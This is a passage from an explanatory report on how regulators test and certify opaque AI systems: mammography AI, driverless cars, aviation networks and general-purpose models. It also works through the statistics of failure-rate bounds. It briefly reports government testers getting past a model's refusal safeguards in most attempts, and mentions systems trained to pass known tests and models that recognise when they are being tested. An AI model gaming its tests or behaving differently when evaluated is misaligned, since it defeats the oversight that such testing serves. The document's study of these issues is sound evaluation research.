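In the trial's early results, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. But finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, since some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which screening fails to catch in time and doctors diagnose after a clear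 result and before the next screening is due, or within two years.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had planned to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more. The confidence interval for the ratio, 0.65 to 1.18, narrowly rules that out. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

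The Transpara mammography trial suggests that one radiologist using the AI system can safely replace two for most mammograms, at least under the conditions tested, which were one country, one type of mammography machine, and fairly experienced radiologists. The news service ecancer reported, in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12 per cent, but the trial did not establish this. It counted 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

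MASAI is good evidence that researchers can evaluate an opaque system without reading its weights, but poor evidence that authorities require such an evaluation first. Nearly five years passed between the first enrolment and the main result. By then ScreenPoint had released a newer version of Transpara for clinical use (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*), and many Swedish regions had started to adopt AI-supported screening (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*). Waiting for the trial would have left women without a method that finds more cancers, but because regulators did not wait, hospitals could buy a product before anyone knew whether it left more cancers undetected.

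Other countries still want their own evidence. In November 2026 England began a trial of AI tools in breast screening that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Driverless vehicles: several kinds of evidence at once

A driverless car must handle far more situations than a retinal camera, and no trial could include them all, so regulators have asked for several kinds of evidence. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and road trials to show that a vehicle is at least as safe as a competent human driver.

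In a simulator, engineers can have a child run into the road from behind a parked van thousands of times, at different speeds, distances and light levels, without anyone getting hurt. But the results are only as good as the simulator. On a test track, engineers can stage some of the same events with a real car and a dummy, and check whether the car brakes when the simulator predicted it would. Road trials then expose the car to things that nobody thought to simulate, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

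The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management, including how the company finds hazards, who can stop a release, and what happens after an accident. Once vehicles are on sale, the manufacturer must monitor and report on their performance, and each vehicle must record data relevant to safety.

The manufacturer brings all of this together in a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. In the example above, the manufacturer might claim that the car avoids hitting children wherever a competent driver could, cite the simulations and track tests, and explain why the simulator is reliable. An assessor can then challenge any step of the argument.

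The rules for automated driving systems do not set a single performance figure that every vehicle must reach. A co-chair of the group that drafted them said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In the field where AI testing is perhaps most developed, regulators decided that passing tests was not enough, and they chose to inspect the company rather than the model's weights.

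This choice is reasonable because fatal crashes are so rare per kilometre that a feasible road trial provides little evidence about them, and because a manufacturer that knows the list of tests can train its system to pass them. But a well-run company can still produce a faulty network. A safety case also has no pass mark, so the outcome depends on the assessor's skill and strictness.

The forum passed the same rules under two treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that under the 1958 treaty, a vehicle that one member country approves can go on sale in the others without further checks. A lenient authority could therefore do more damage under that treaty than in the EU's sandboxes, where a notified body can ask for the missing tests. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such mutual recognition.

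### When the UN rules take effect

As of early December 2026, the UN regulation under the 1958 treaty is not in force, so no vehicle has been approved under it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave the expected effective date as about a month after the June vote, which was too early for this version. A United Nations treaty notice (2026) shows that the Secretary-General received the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 28 July. The draft will count as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of the notice. The forum's officials expect it to enter into force in January 2027.

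In December 2021 Germany's vehicle authority granted a narrower approval to Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under an earlier UN regulation. The system could drive in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour, with a driver ready to take over. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended them in March 2026.

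The largest driverless taxi fleets developed under different rules. CTV News reports that China and the United States together had about 8,000 driverless taxis at the end of 2025. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves the driving system before use, although some states require permits. These fleets are evidence that companies can deploy opaque driving systems, but not that a certifier has found a way to approve them.

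### Learning assurance in aviation

DO-178C calls for ordinary code to be traceable to written requirements, but aviation regulators can't trace a network's weights this way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed to address this with what it calls learning assurance. An applicant would show that it has found and corrected errors in the data and the training process, and would also test the finished network.

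EASA worked out some of the ideas with Daedalean, a Swiss company whose neural network finds a runway in camera images to help guide a landing. For a system like that, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The applicant defines the operational domain: which kinds of runway, in what weather and light, from what heights and angles.
2. It works out what images it needs to represent that domain, then checks that it has them and that their labels are correct.
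3. It keeps the test images separate from those used in training, so that the network cannot score well by memorising them.
4. It records how it trained the network and why it chose that method.
5. It tests the network on the separate images and on difficult versions of them, with glare or a dirty lens, for instance. It also estimates how much worse the network might do on images it has never seen.
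6. It checks that the network still works the same way on the aircraft's computer, where engineers may have simplified the arithmetic to make it run faster.

The usual safety assessment of the aircraft still applies. Engineers might have another instrument check the runway's position, so that a network error alone could not cause a crash.

The second step is the most important addition to ordinary testing. It would have shown that the lender's file had too few high earners with missed payments. A test set drawn from the same file would have had the same gap. But the step works only if someone thinks to check that combination, and nobody can list every combination that might matter, especially for camera images.

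EASA has moved towards approval in stages. Its March 2024 guidance covers systems that assist a pilot or share tasks with one, but not more autonomous systems or networks that keep learning in flight. In November 2025 the agency put its first proposed rules on AI out for consultation, and it planned a second proposal to adapt them to the different branches of aviation. By then it had not certified a neural network for a safety-critical function on an airliner. Learning assurance is a careful plan for certifying such networks, but it has not yet been shown to work.

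### General-purpose models: testing without certification

The UK and US governments test some general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks such as writing, programming and answering questions, before companies release them. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, runs the UK's tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was also called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, runs the US tests. In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it early access to their models.

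Later that year the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured how much it could help with biological research, hacking and software development. Some tests were sets of questions. In others, the model worked as an agent, with tools and a goal such as breaking into a practice computer system. The testers also tried to get past the safeguards meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests, and in most cases succeeded. Anthropic released the model before the report came out. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they'd had limited time and resources.

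This was not certification, because the institutes set no requirements for the model to pass or fail and had no power to block its release. Their tests can help a company find problems and help a government learn what new models can do, but a customer can't treat the results as approval.

The EU has gone further by making evaluation a legal duty for companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Article 55 of the AI Act requires them to use up-to-date methods and to document their attempts to make the models misbehave. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under a more detailed voluntary code of practice, companies that sign report on a model's risks to the AI Office and bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find qualified ones.

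These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reports. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself and demand access to the source code for that purpose, which is a stronger right than the Act gives the authority running a sandbox.

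Under the EU's system, the company evaluates its own model and can release it without approval, so this is not certification either. If the Commission later finds the evaluation inadequate, it can demand changes, restrict the model or have it withdrawn. This is closer to filing a tax return, which the authority may investigate, than to the FDA's decision on IDx-DR.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, share Casper and colleagues' objection to relying on black-box access, and add that outside testing of these models lacks widely recognised standards. For high-risk medical devices, by contrast, they note that EU law requires an outside assessment that often covers the algorithms and training data. They are right about standards, which would be needed before anyone could issue a meaningful certificate. But they also say that black-box testing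 mostly amounts to "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe", which is too harsh on the better tests. Testers can give a model a practice network to break into and see whether it gets in, without relying on what it says about itself.

### Why the eye test was easier to approve

The cases differ in how broad the task is, how often harm occurs, and how easily someone can spot the system's mistakes.

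| System | Breadth of task | Frequency of harm | Recognising an error | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | One disease, one kind of photograph | Missed about 1 in 8 people with the disease in its trial | Experts can check with better images | Authorised in 2018 after a trial |
| AI in breast screening | One kind of image, with a radiologist deciding | Fewer than 2 interval cancers per 1,000 women | May take two years | On sale before the main trial |
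| Driverless vehicles | Any traffic the vehicle may meet in its approved area | Deadly crashes are very rare per kilometre | A crash is obvious, a risky decision less so | UN regulation not yet in force |
| Runway-finding network | One function in defined conditions | Must be extremely rare | Another instrument can often check | Route to approval still developing |
| General-purpose models | Almost anything people can type | Wrong answers are common, disasters rare | Many tasks have no agreed right answer | Tested, not certified |

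How big a trial has to be depends largely on how common the harm is. In the IDx-DR trial, 198 of the 819 people had the disease, partly because the researchers had sought out patients at higher risk. A breast-screening trial of 819 women would probably find only one or two interval cancers, too few to compare two methods. MASAI enrolled more than 100,000 women and still could not show whether AI reduced interval cancers.

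A narrow task makes it easier to choose test cases, but testing alone isn't enough when failures must be extremely rare. Finding a runway is about as narrow a task as finding retinopathy, but a plane may not get another attempt if the system fails, whereas a patient whose retinopathy is missed can be tested again the next year. This is why EASA wants evidence about the data and training, even though the task looks simple to test.

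For general-purpose models, all three conditions are unfavourable. Testers can count a model's wrong answers to medical questions, but they can't infer from that how often it will write insecure code, and there is no sensible way to average the two error rates. Test evidence would be more useful for a narrower product built on such a model. SmartGuideline, the AI Airlock's guideline assistant, answers one kind of question from approved documents, and a doctor can check each answer against the source. A regulator could define what counts as an error for that product, and test for it, without approving everything the underlying language model can do.

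## How low a failure rate can tests establish?

An authority that certifies a system on test evidence needs a failure bound, an upper limit on the system's failure rate at a stated confidence level. The number of tests required depends mostly on how rare failures must be. A few thousand tests can support a limit of one failure in a thousand uses, but a limit of one in a billion takes billions of tests, even if the system passes every one.

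### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a system fails on a random input from its operational domain with unknown probability p, and an assessor tests it on n such inputs. Each trial succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the others, all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

An assessor who presumes non-compliance wants to rule out high values of p. If a failure rate of p would produce a clean run with probability α or less, then a clean run lets the assessor reject that rate, and every higher one, with confidence 1 − α. The condition is

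(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

and solving it for n gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/α) / p

For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, so n trials without a failure give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains how drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. If none of 3,000 patients has a stroke, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. By the same formula, accepting 20 good borrowers out of 20 could not prove that the loan network refuses fewer than 5 per cent of them, because that would take 59 acceptances without a refusal.

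For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. An assessor then needs about 4,600 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 4.6 billion to show one below 1 in a billion.

The rule also works for subgroups, but the bound is often much weaker. Say the loan network handles 5,000 test applicants correctly, but only 30 of them are high earners with missed payments. The bound on the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 for applicants overall, but about 10 per cent for those high earners, even at the lower confidence level.

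Even a good system can fail a test that allows no failures. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 uses, a system that fails once in 10,000 is ten times better than required, but it still has a 37 per cent chance of failing at least once in 4,600 trials. The assessor can decide beforehand to allow one failure, but then needs about 6,600 trials to establish the limit with the same confidence. If the developer retrains the network after a failure, the count has to start again with new inputs. Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. If a developer submits 20 networks that each have a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one will get through 4,600 trials without a failure.

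Testers can easily overlook whether their trials are independent. Ten thousand video frames from ten drives are closer to ten trials than to ten thousand, because a car that detects a pedestrian in one frame will probably detect the same pedestrian in the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how to make reliability claims when test results may be correlated. It finds that consecutive failures call for more additional testing than the same number of scattered failures.

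### Why Hoeffding's inequality needs so many more tests

Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, is a more general way to bound an average. It applies to any independent quantities that stay between 0 and 1, not just to counts of failures. If μ is the true average and m is the average of n samples, then for any margin t

P(μ − m ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to α gives n = ln(1/α) / (2t²). Even if the assessor observes no failures (m = 0), the upper limit on the failure rate is t, so the margin can't be larger than the target.

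| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed at 99% confidence | Samples needed with Hoeffding's inequality, also at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 × 10¹² |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Both columns are for a test with no failures. The second method needs far more samples because its inequality must also hold for quantities that vary as much as coin tosses. It doesn't use the fact that rare failures vary much less.

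A computer that could check a million inputs a second would finish 4.6 billion trials in 77 minutes, but 2.3 × 10¹⁸ would take it about 73,000 years. So if a network takes little compute to run and the assessor uses the right formula, computing time doesn't rule out a bound of one in a billion. It is harder to obtain billions of independent, realistic inputs and know the correct answer to each. A lender with records of 100,000 loans can't establish a bound much below 1 in 22,000.

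### A certificate with a number on it

Levy and Perl criticize the AI Act for setting no numerical limit on risk, and they propose a certificate that would include one. Their procedure has two stages, with different people responsible for each.

In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the domain of inputs to which it applies, which consists of variations on ordinary inputs, such as sensor noise or a rephrased question. Levy and Perl compare the acceptable rate to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate for the sake of mobility. Engineers can't derive such a figure on technical grounds alone, so Levy and Perl want the authority to publish it, with reasons, before anyone tests the system.

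In the second stage, the developer samples the system's outputs and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes only if the bound is at or below the authority's limit. Other assessors can repeat the test with the same settings and may overturn the certificate. A material change to the system, or to where people use it, requires a new test. These tests need only black-box access.

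The first stage is the stronger part of the proposal. A public limit would replace the thresholds that providers choose under Article 9 of the AI Act. The idea doesn't depend on any particular statistical method, so an authority could adopt it with the simple clean-run test. Levy and Perl instead rely on two methods, RoMA and gRoMA.

### How RoMA and gRoMA estimate a rate

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) estimates how often small random changes to an image make a network misclassify it. Levy and Katz considered counting the failures directly impractical, because failures are usually so rare that a tester would need too many samples. Their method works on classifiers, which give every possible label a confidence score and choose the label with the highest. It estimates the failure rate from the scores of altered images that the network still classified correctly.

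1. The tester takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes, say, 1,000 copies of it. Each copy has small random changes to its pixels, none larger than a set size.
2. The network classifies the copies, and the tester records the highest score that any wrong label received for each one.
3. A statistical check, the Anderson-Darling test, indicates whether these scores fit a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, the tester applies a Box-Cox transformation, which rescales the scores with a power function, and checks again. If they still don't fit, the method gives no result.
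4. The tester calculates the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and uses the bell curve to estimate what share of all possible changes would push a wrong label's score above a chosen threshold.

In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the wrong-label scores for 10,000 randomly changed copies of an image had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. They set the threshold for a confident mistake at 0.6, about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. About 4 per cent of a bell curve lies above that point, so they estimated that 4 per cent of random changes would cause a confident mistake.

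Before the transformation, fewer than 13 per cent of the 10,000 test images produced normally distributed scores. With it, the method gave a result in 82 per cent of cases in one experiment and 90 per cent in another. A certifier would need another way to assess the images without a result, since there is no reason to assume they are safe.

RoMA estimates a network's robustness around a single image. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends this to a whole category by running RoMA on a sample of the category's images and averaging the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in the average. In a test on a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, with 100 images per category, the robustness scores were between 99.52 and 99.91 per cent.

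Scoring each category separately is useful because a single average can hide large differences between categories. In Levy and Katz's earlier experiment, random changes caused confident mistakes in 2.9 per cent of cases for cats but 0.6 per cent for trucks. Levy and Katz suggest that the buyer of a system for reading traffic signs might demand a higher score for stop signs than for parking signs.

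### The braking example

Levy and Perl apply their procedure to a car's automatic emergency brake, which uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. They borrow aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and divide it among three causes of failure: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor. They weight each cause by how often the car encounters it.

For example, suppose glare is present 2 per cent of the time, scratches 1 per cent, and noise always. The authority could allow failure rates of 10⁻⁸ for glare, 3 × 10⁻⁸ for scratches and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for noise. Weighted by how often each condition occurs, these add up to 10⁻⁹. The method lets engineers accept a higher failure rate in rare conditions, but it doesn't account for causes missing from the list, such as a pedestrian carrying a large box.

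Levy and Perl's example doesn't include any measurements. They don't name a network, give the number of images sampled or report a failure rate. They call the example a structured proof of concept and say that full validation would require a real deployed system. The example therefore shows what a certificate would contain, but not that any braking system could qualify for one.

### Is the method accurate enough?

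Levy and Perl support their claim that RoMA is accurate by citing a comparison in which its estimates were within 1 per cent of the exact figures. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) made that comparison using an algorithm that calculates the exact share of failing inputs. The algorithm finished on only six small networks, which failed on between 10.6 and 95 per cent of inputs. RoMA's largest error on these was one percentage point. On five networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, the algorithm was still running after 24 hours, so there were no exact figures to check RoMA's estimates against.

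That is good accuracy for a network that fails a tenth of the time. But one percentage point is ten million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about whether RoMA can measure rates that low.

RoMA reaches very low rates by extrapolation. For a rate of one in a billion, the threshold has to be about six standard deviations above the mean, but the highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is usually only a little more than three above it. The method assumes that the normal distribution continues to hold across that gap, where small departures from it matter a great deal. For instance, a *t* distribution with 30 degrees of freedom is so close to normal that a check on 1,000 scores would usually miss the difference. With the same standard deviation, it has almost 400 times as much probability beyond six standard deviations.

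Some failures don't follow a smooth curve. If one in a million of the possible changes triggers a serious error, 1,000 samples will miss every such change 99.9 per cent of the time, and the scores from those samples may look normal.

gRoMA adds a further source of error when it averages over images. In their test, Levy and colleagues accepted a margin of 5 percentage points, which is 50 million times the target in the braking example. Even that margin depended on a questionable step. Hoeffding's inequality needs limits that the values can never cross, which for these scores are 0 and 1. With 100 images and those limits, it allows up to a 61 per cent chance that the average overstates robustness by 5 points or more.

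The gRoMA paper instead used limits five standard deviations either side of the average, and calculated that the chance of exceeding the margin was below 0.16 per cent in every category. But a few very fragile images could score outside those limits, and these are the ones a certifier most needs to know about.

A more basic problem is that gRoMA only scores images that the network classifies correctly before they are altered. The network in the gRoMA test got 6.3 per cent of its unaltered test images wrong, and those mistakes didn't lower its robustness score. The braking example uses the same procedure, so a network that missed one pedestrian in 20 in unaltered images could still get an excellent score if it reliably detected the other 19 after their images were altered. The result therefore isn't an upper bound on the brake's overall failure rate, although Levy and Perl describe it as one.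 An assessor would have to measure the error rate on unaltered images separately and add it to the result.

Levy and Perl also compare aviation's limit, which is a rate per hour, with RoMA's estimate, which is a rate per input, without converting them to the same unit. If the brake analyses ten images a second, it processes 36,000 an hour, and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour becomes about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that the brake meets that limit would then take about 166 trillion test images without a failure.

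This conversion assumes that each wrong answer makes the brake fail and that errors are independent. Neither assumption is quite right. The car may recover if it detects the pedestrian a tenth of a second later. But a network that misses someone in dark clothing in one image may miss them in every image until the collision. An authority would have to define what counts as a failure of the whole braking system, such as not stopping in time, before it could set a meaningful limit.

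### What Levy and Perl concede

Levy and Perl acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They describe RoMA and gRoMA as academic methods that industry has not adopted, and warn that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so that an unsafe system is certified. They also say that Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative that adequately safe networks could fail to pass. Even when all the assumptions hold, there is still a probability α that the true failure rate is above the limit.

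The certificate would not cover deliberate attacks, fairness, explanations or inputs outside the agreed domain. Whether the sampled inputs match those in real use is a separate problem. An authority could also choose a domain that leaves out the real hazards, and the developer's system could then pass without being tested on them.

They also concede that the formal guarantee doesn't hold when the scores don't fit a bell curve. The scores didn't fit one when Levy, Ashrov and Katz tested how typing errors affected a language model that judges whether a film review is positive. RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact figures, but the model failed on more than 5 per cent of the altered sentences, so this was again a test of common failures.

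For such cases, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing or changing the input domain until the scores fit the distribution, and marking the rest as uncertified. This is honest as long as the certificate clearly states which inputs it excludes. But people make typing errors, so if the system's users will type their own text, an authority should refuse a certificate that excludes such errors.

### The same limit in ordinary software

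Engineers knew about this problem long before modern neural networks. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. Software that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114 years.

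Butler and Finelli of NASA also looked at whether developers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend had continued, the program would have met the target after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug shows up less often than the one before, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

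Accelerated testing, which runs tests faster than real use, can help in some cases. Suppose a system receives one input a month in service, and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that the expected wait for a failure then falls to 16 days. Accelerated testing doesn't help with flight-control software, because that software already handles ten or more inputs a second. The tester also has to check whether each answer is right, which may take longer than producing it.

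Some of their assumptions about cost are out of date for AI. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive flight system, but a developer can now run thousands of copies of a neural network on rented computers. A loan network also resembles their slow system, because it might receive a hundred applications an hour but could score millions in that time. However, the lender can't use faster computers to find out which refused applicants would have repaid.

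Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. In this approach, an assessor starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and updates it as results come in. For an assessor who starts with no opinion and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, they calculated that the probability of at least t more is

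t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the system will run another 1,000 without one. To have an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the assessor must already have seen the system run for a billion hours without failing. An assessor who needs an even chance of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 must more or less believe before testing that the system can run for a million hours without failing.

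They then asked what could justify such a strong belief. A good record with earlier products provides limited support. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, the probability that the next will succeed is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. Combining a good record with a long, clean test gives more confidence than either does alone, but they didn't expect a dramatic improvement. They concluded that nobody had a way to validate such low failure rates in complex software.

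The limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour seems reasonable, so authorities should probably not relax it. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a system that just meets the limit would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Neither paper's argument depends on the software being a neural network. Black-box tests can't establish extremely low failure rates for conventional programs either, which helps explain why DO-178C relies on inspection. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

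### How far must a driverless car drive?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the clean-run formula to cars. In the United States, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

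The figure of 275 million miles assumes the most favourable case, in which the cars cause no deaths. If they did cause deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20 per cent would take the fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes a RAND figure of 5 billion miles for showing that cars are 20 per cent *safer* than people, but objects that such estimates rely on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from an exact formula.

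Testing is much more practical for common harms. Police-reported injuries occurred 77 times per 100 million miles of human driving, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars injure people no more often than human drivers do, and a developer could cover that distance before release.

Commercial fleets have since made the larger figure easier to reach. If each of the roughly 8,000 driverless taxis in China and the United States covered 100 miles a day, together they would drive 292 million miles a year. But those taxis belong to different companies and run different software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that test miles support a reliability claim only if the vehicles used the same version of the software. Companies also collect these miles after release, when the public is already exposed to the risk.

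### Counting the evidence from before the test

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues object that calculations like RAND's ignore what engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. Their Bayesian method includes this knowledge while trying not to overstate the car's safety.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could honestly supply one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the most pessimistic conclusion, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains.

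Suppose the limit b is the human death rate, and an assessor has confidence c that a car's rate is no higher than g, a tenth of that. The most pessimistic prior places probability c at exactly g and all the rest just above b. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car meets the limit is then at least

c·e^(−ng) / [c·e^(−ng) + (1 − c)·e^(−nb)]

If the assessor starts with a 90 per cent probability that the limit is met, about 76 million clean miles raise it to 95 per cent. This is roughly a quarter of the RAND figure, although a Bayesian probability isn't quite the same as classical confidence. An assessor who starts at 50 per cent needs 300 million miles, and one who starts at 95 per cent needs none.

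The result depends heavily on the starting belief, so the argument becomes mostly about how the assessor justifies that belief. In a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher on the Bayesian work defended it as more realistic than RAND's approach, arguing that nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking many precautions. The researcher also conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove and that much depends on the initial confidence.

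Because a neural network is a black box, assessors cannot gain any of this confidence by inspecting its design. Developers can still offer checks on the training data, simulator results, or a second sensor that works independently, and a mathematical proof about the network could also help where one is possible. A developer that asks for credit for prior evidence is therefore asking the assessor to rely on something besides tests of the finished system.

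### Simulating the dangerous moments

Most miles on the road are uneventful and reveal little about how a car behaves in an emergency. A technique called importance sampling makes emergencies much more common in a simulator, then corrects for this when estimating the failure rate. It weights each failure by how often its situation occurs in real traffic, divided by how often it occurs in the simulator.

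For example, suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every million kilometres of real driving, and a simulator makes it happen once every ten. Over 1,000 simulated kilometres, the car under test faces 100 such events and crashes in two. Each crash has a weight of 10⁻⁶ divided by 10⁻¹, or 10⁻⁵. The estimated crash rate is therefore 2 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per 1,000 kilometres, or one crash every 50 million kilometres.

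Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used AI to choose the dangerous events. They trained simulated drivers on data from real traffic to make hazardous manoeuvres when these would reveal most about the car. Almost nothing happens in most of the data, which would have made ordinary training very slow, so they trained only on the critical moments. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks while its computer received simulated traffic. The method made evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. A similar gain would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000.

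This is the most promising reply, because it produces new evidence about the car instead of relying on an assessor's opinion. But it requires knowing how common each dangerous situation is. If drivers cut in ten times as often as estimated, the true crash rate in the example is one per 5 million kilometres. Levy and Katz also warn that a few failures with very large weights can badly distort an estimate from importance sampling. This can happen when the simulator rarely produces a situation that is fairly common on the road.

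Searching for failures is easier than measuring how often they occur. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites work on dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learning-based methods can actively expose failures. This is useful to a developer even if the importance weights are wrong. A certifier who wants a failure rate needs correct weights and a simulator that includes every kind of event that matters, because a situation the simulator never produces adds nothing to the estimated rate, however often it causes crashes on real roads.

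## Do results from a test environment hold in real use?

A failure bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. The clean-run formula assumes that each trial is a random draw from some population of cases, and it bounds the failure rate only for that population. If users' inputs come from a different population, the bound can be badly wrong even if the assessor calculated it correctly.

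Suppose a model fails on 0.1 per cent of common cases and 10 per cent of rare ones. Rare cases make up 1 per cent of the test but 10 per cent of real use. The overall failure rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs:

Test: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.199%

Use: 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 10% = 1.09%

The model now fails more than five times as often, although nobody has changed it. A test of 10,000 cases would produce about 20 failures, so an assessor could state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.29 per cent. The true rate in use is nearly four times that limit. More testing wouldn't help, because a million cases drawn the same way would only bring the limit closer to 0.2 per cent.

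Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which people use it. The shift in this example is mild because only the mix of cases changes. An assessor who knew the new mix and had counted failures separately for common and rare cases could recalculate the overall failure rate without further tests. The result would be rough, because the test included only about 100 rare cases, and ten failures among them are consistent with a true rate as high as 16 per cent. Recalculating doesn't work if the failure rate *within* a group changes, or if users bring cases that the test didn't include.

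Test results can fail to hold in real use because the inputs differ, the test environment leaves out parts of the real one, people use the system differently, or the model or its surroundings change after approval. This list leaves aside models that recognise when someone is testing them.

### A sepsis warning at a new hospital

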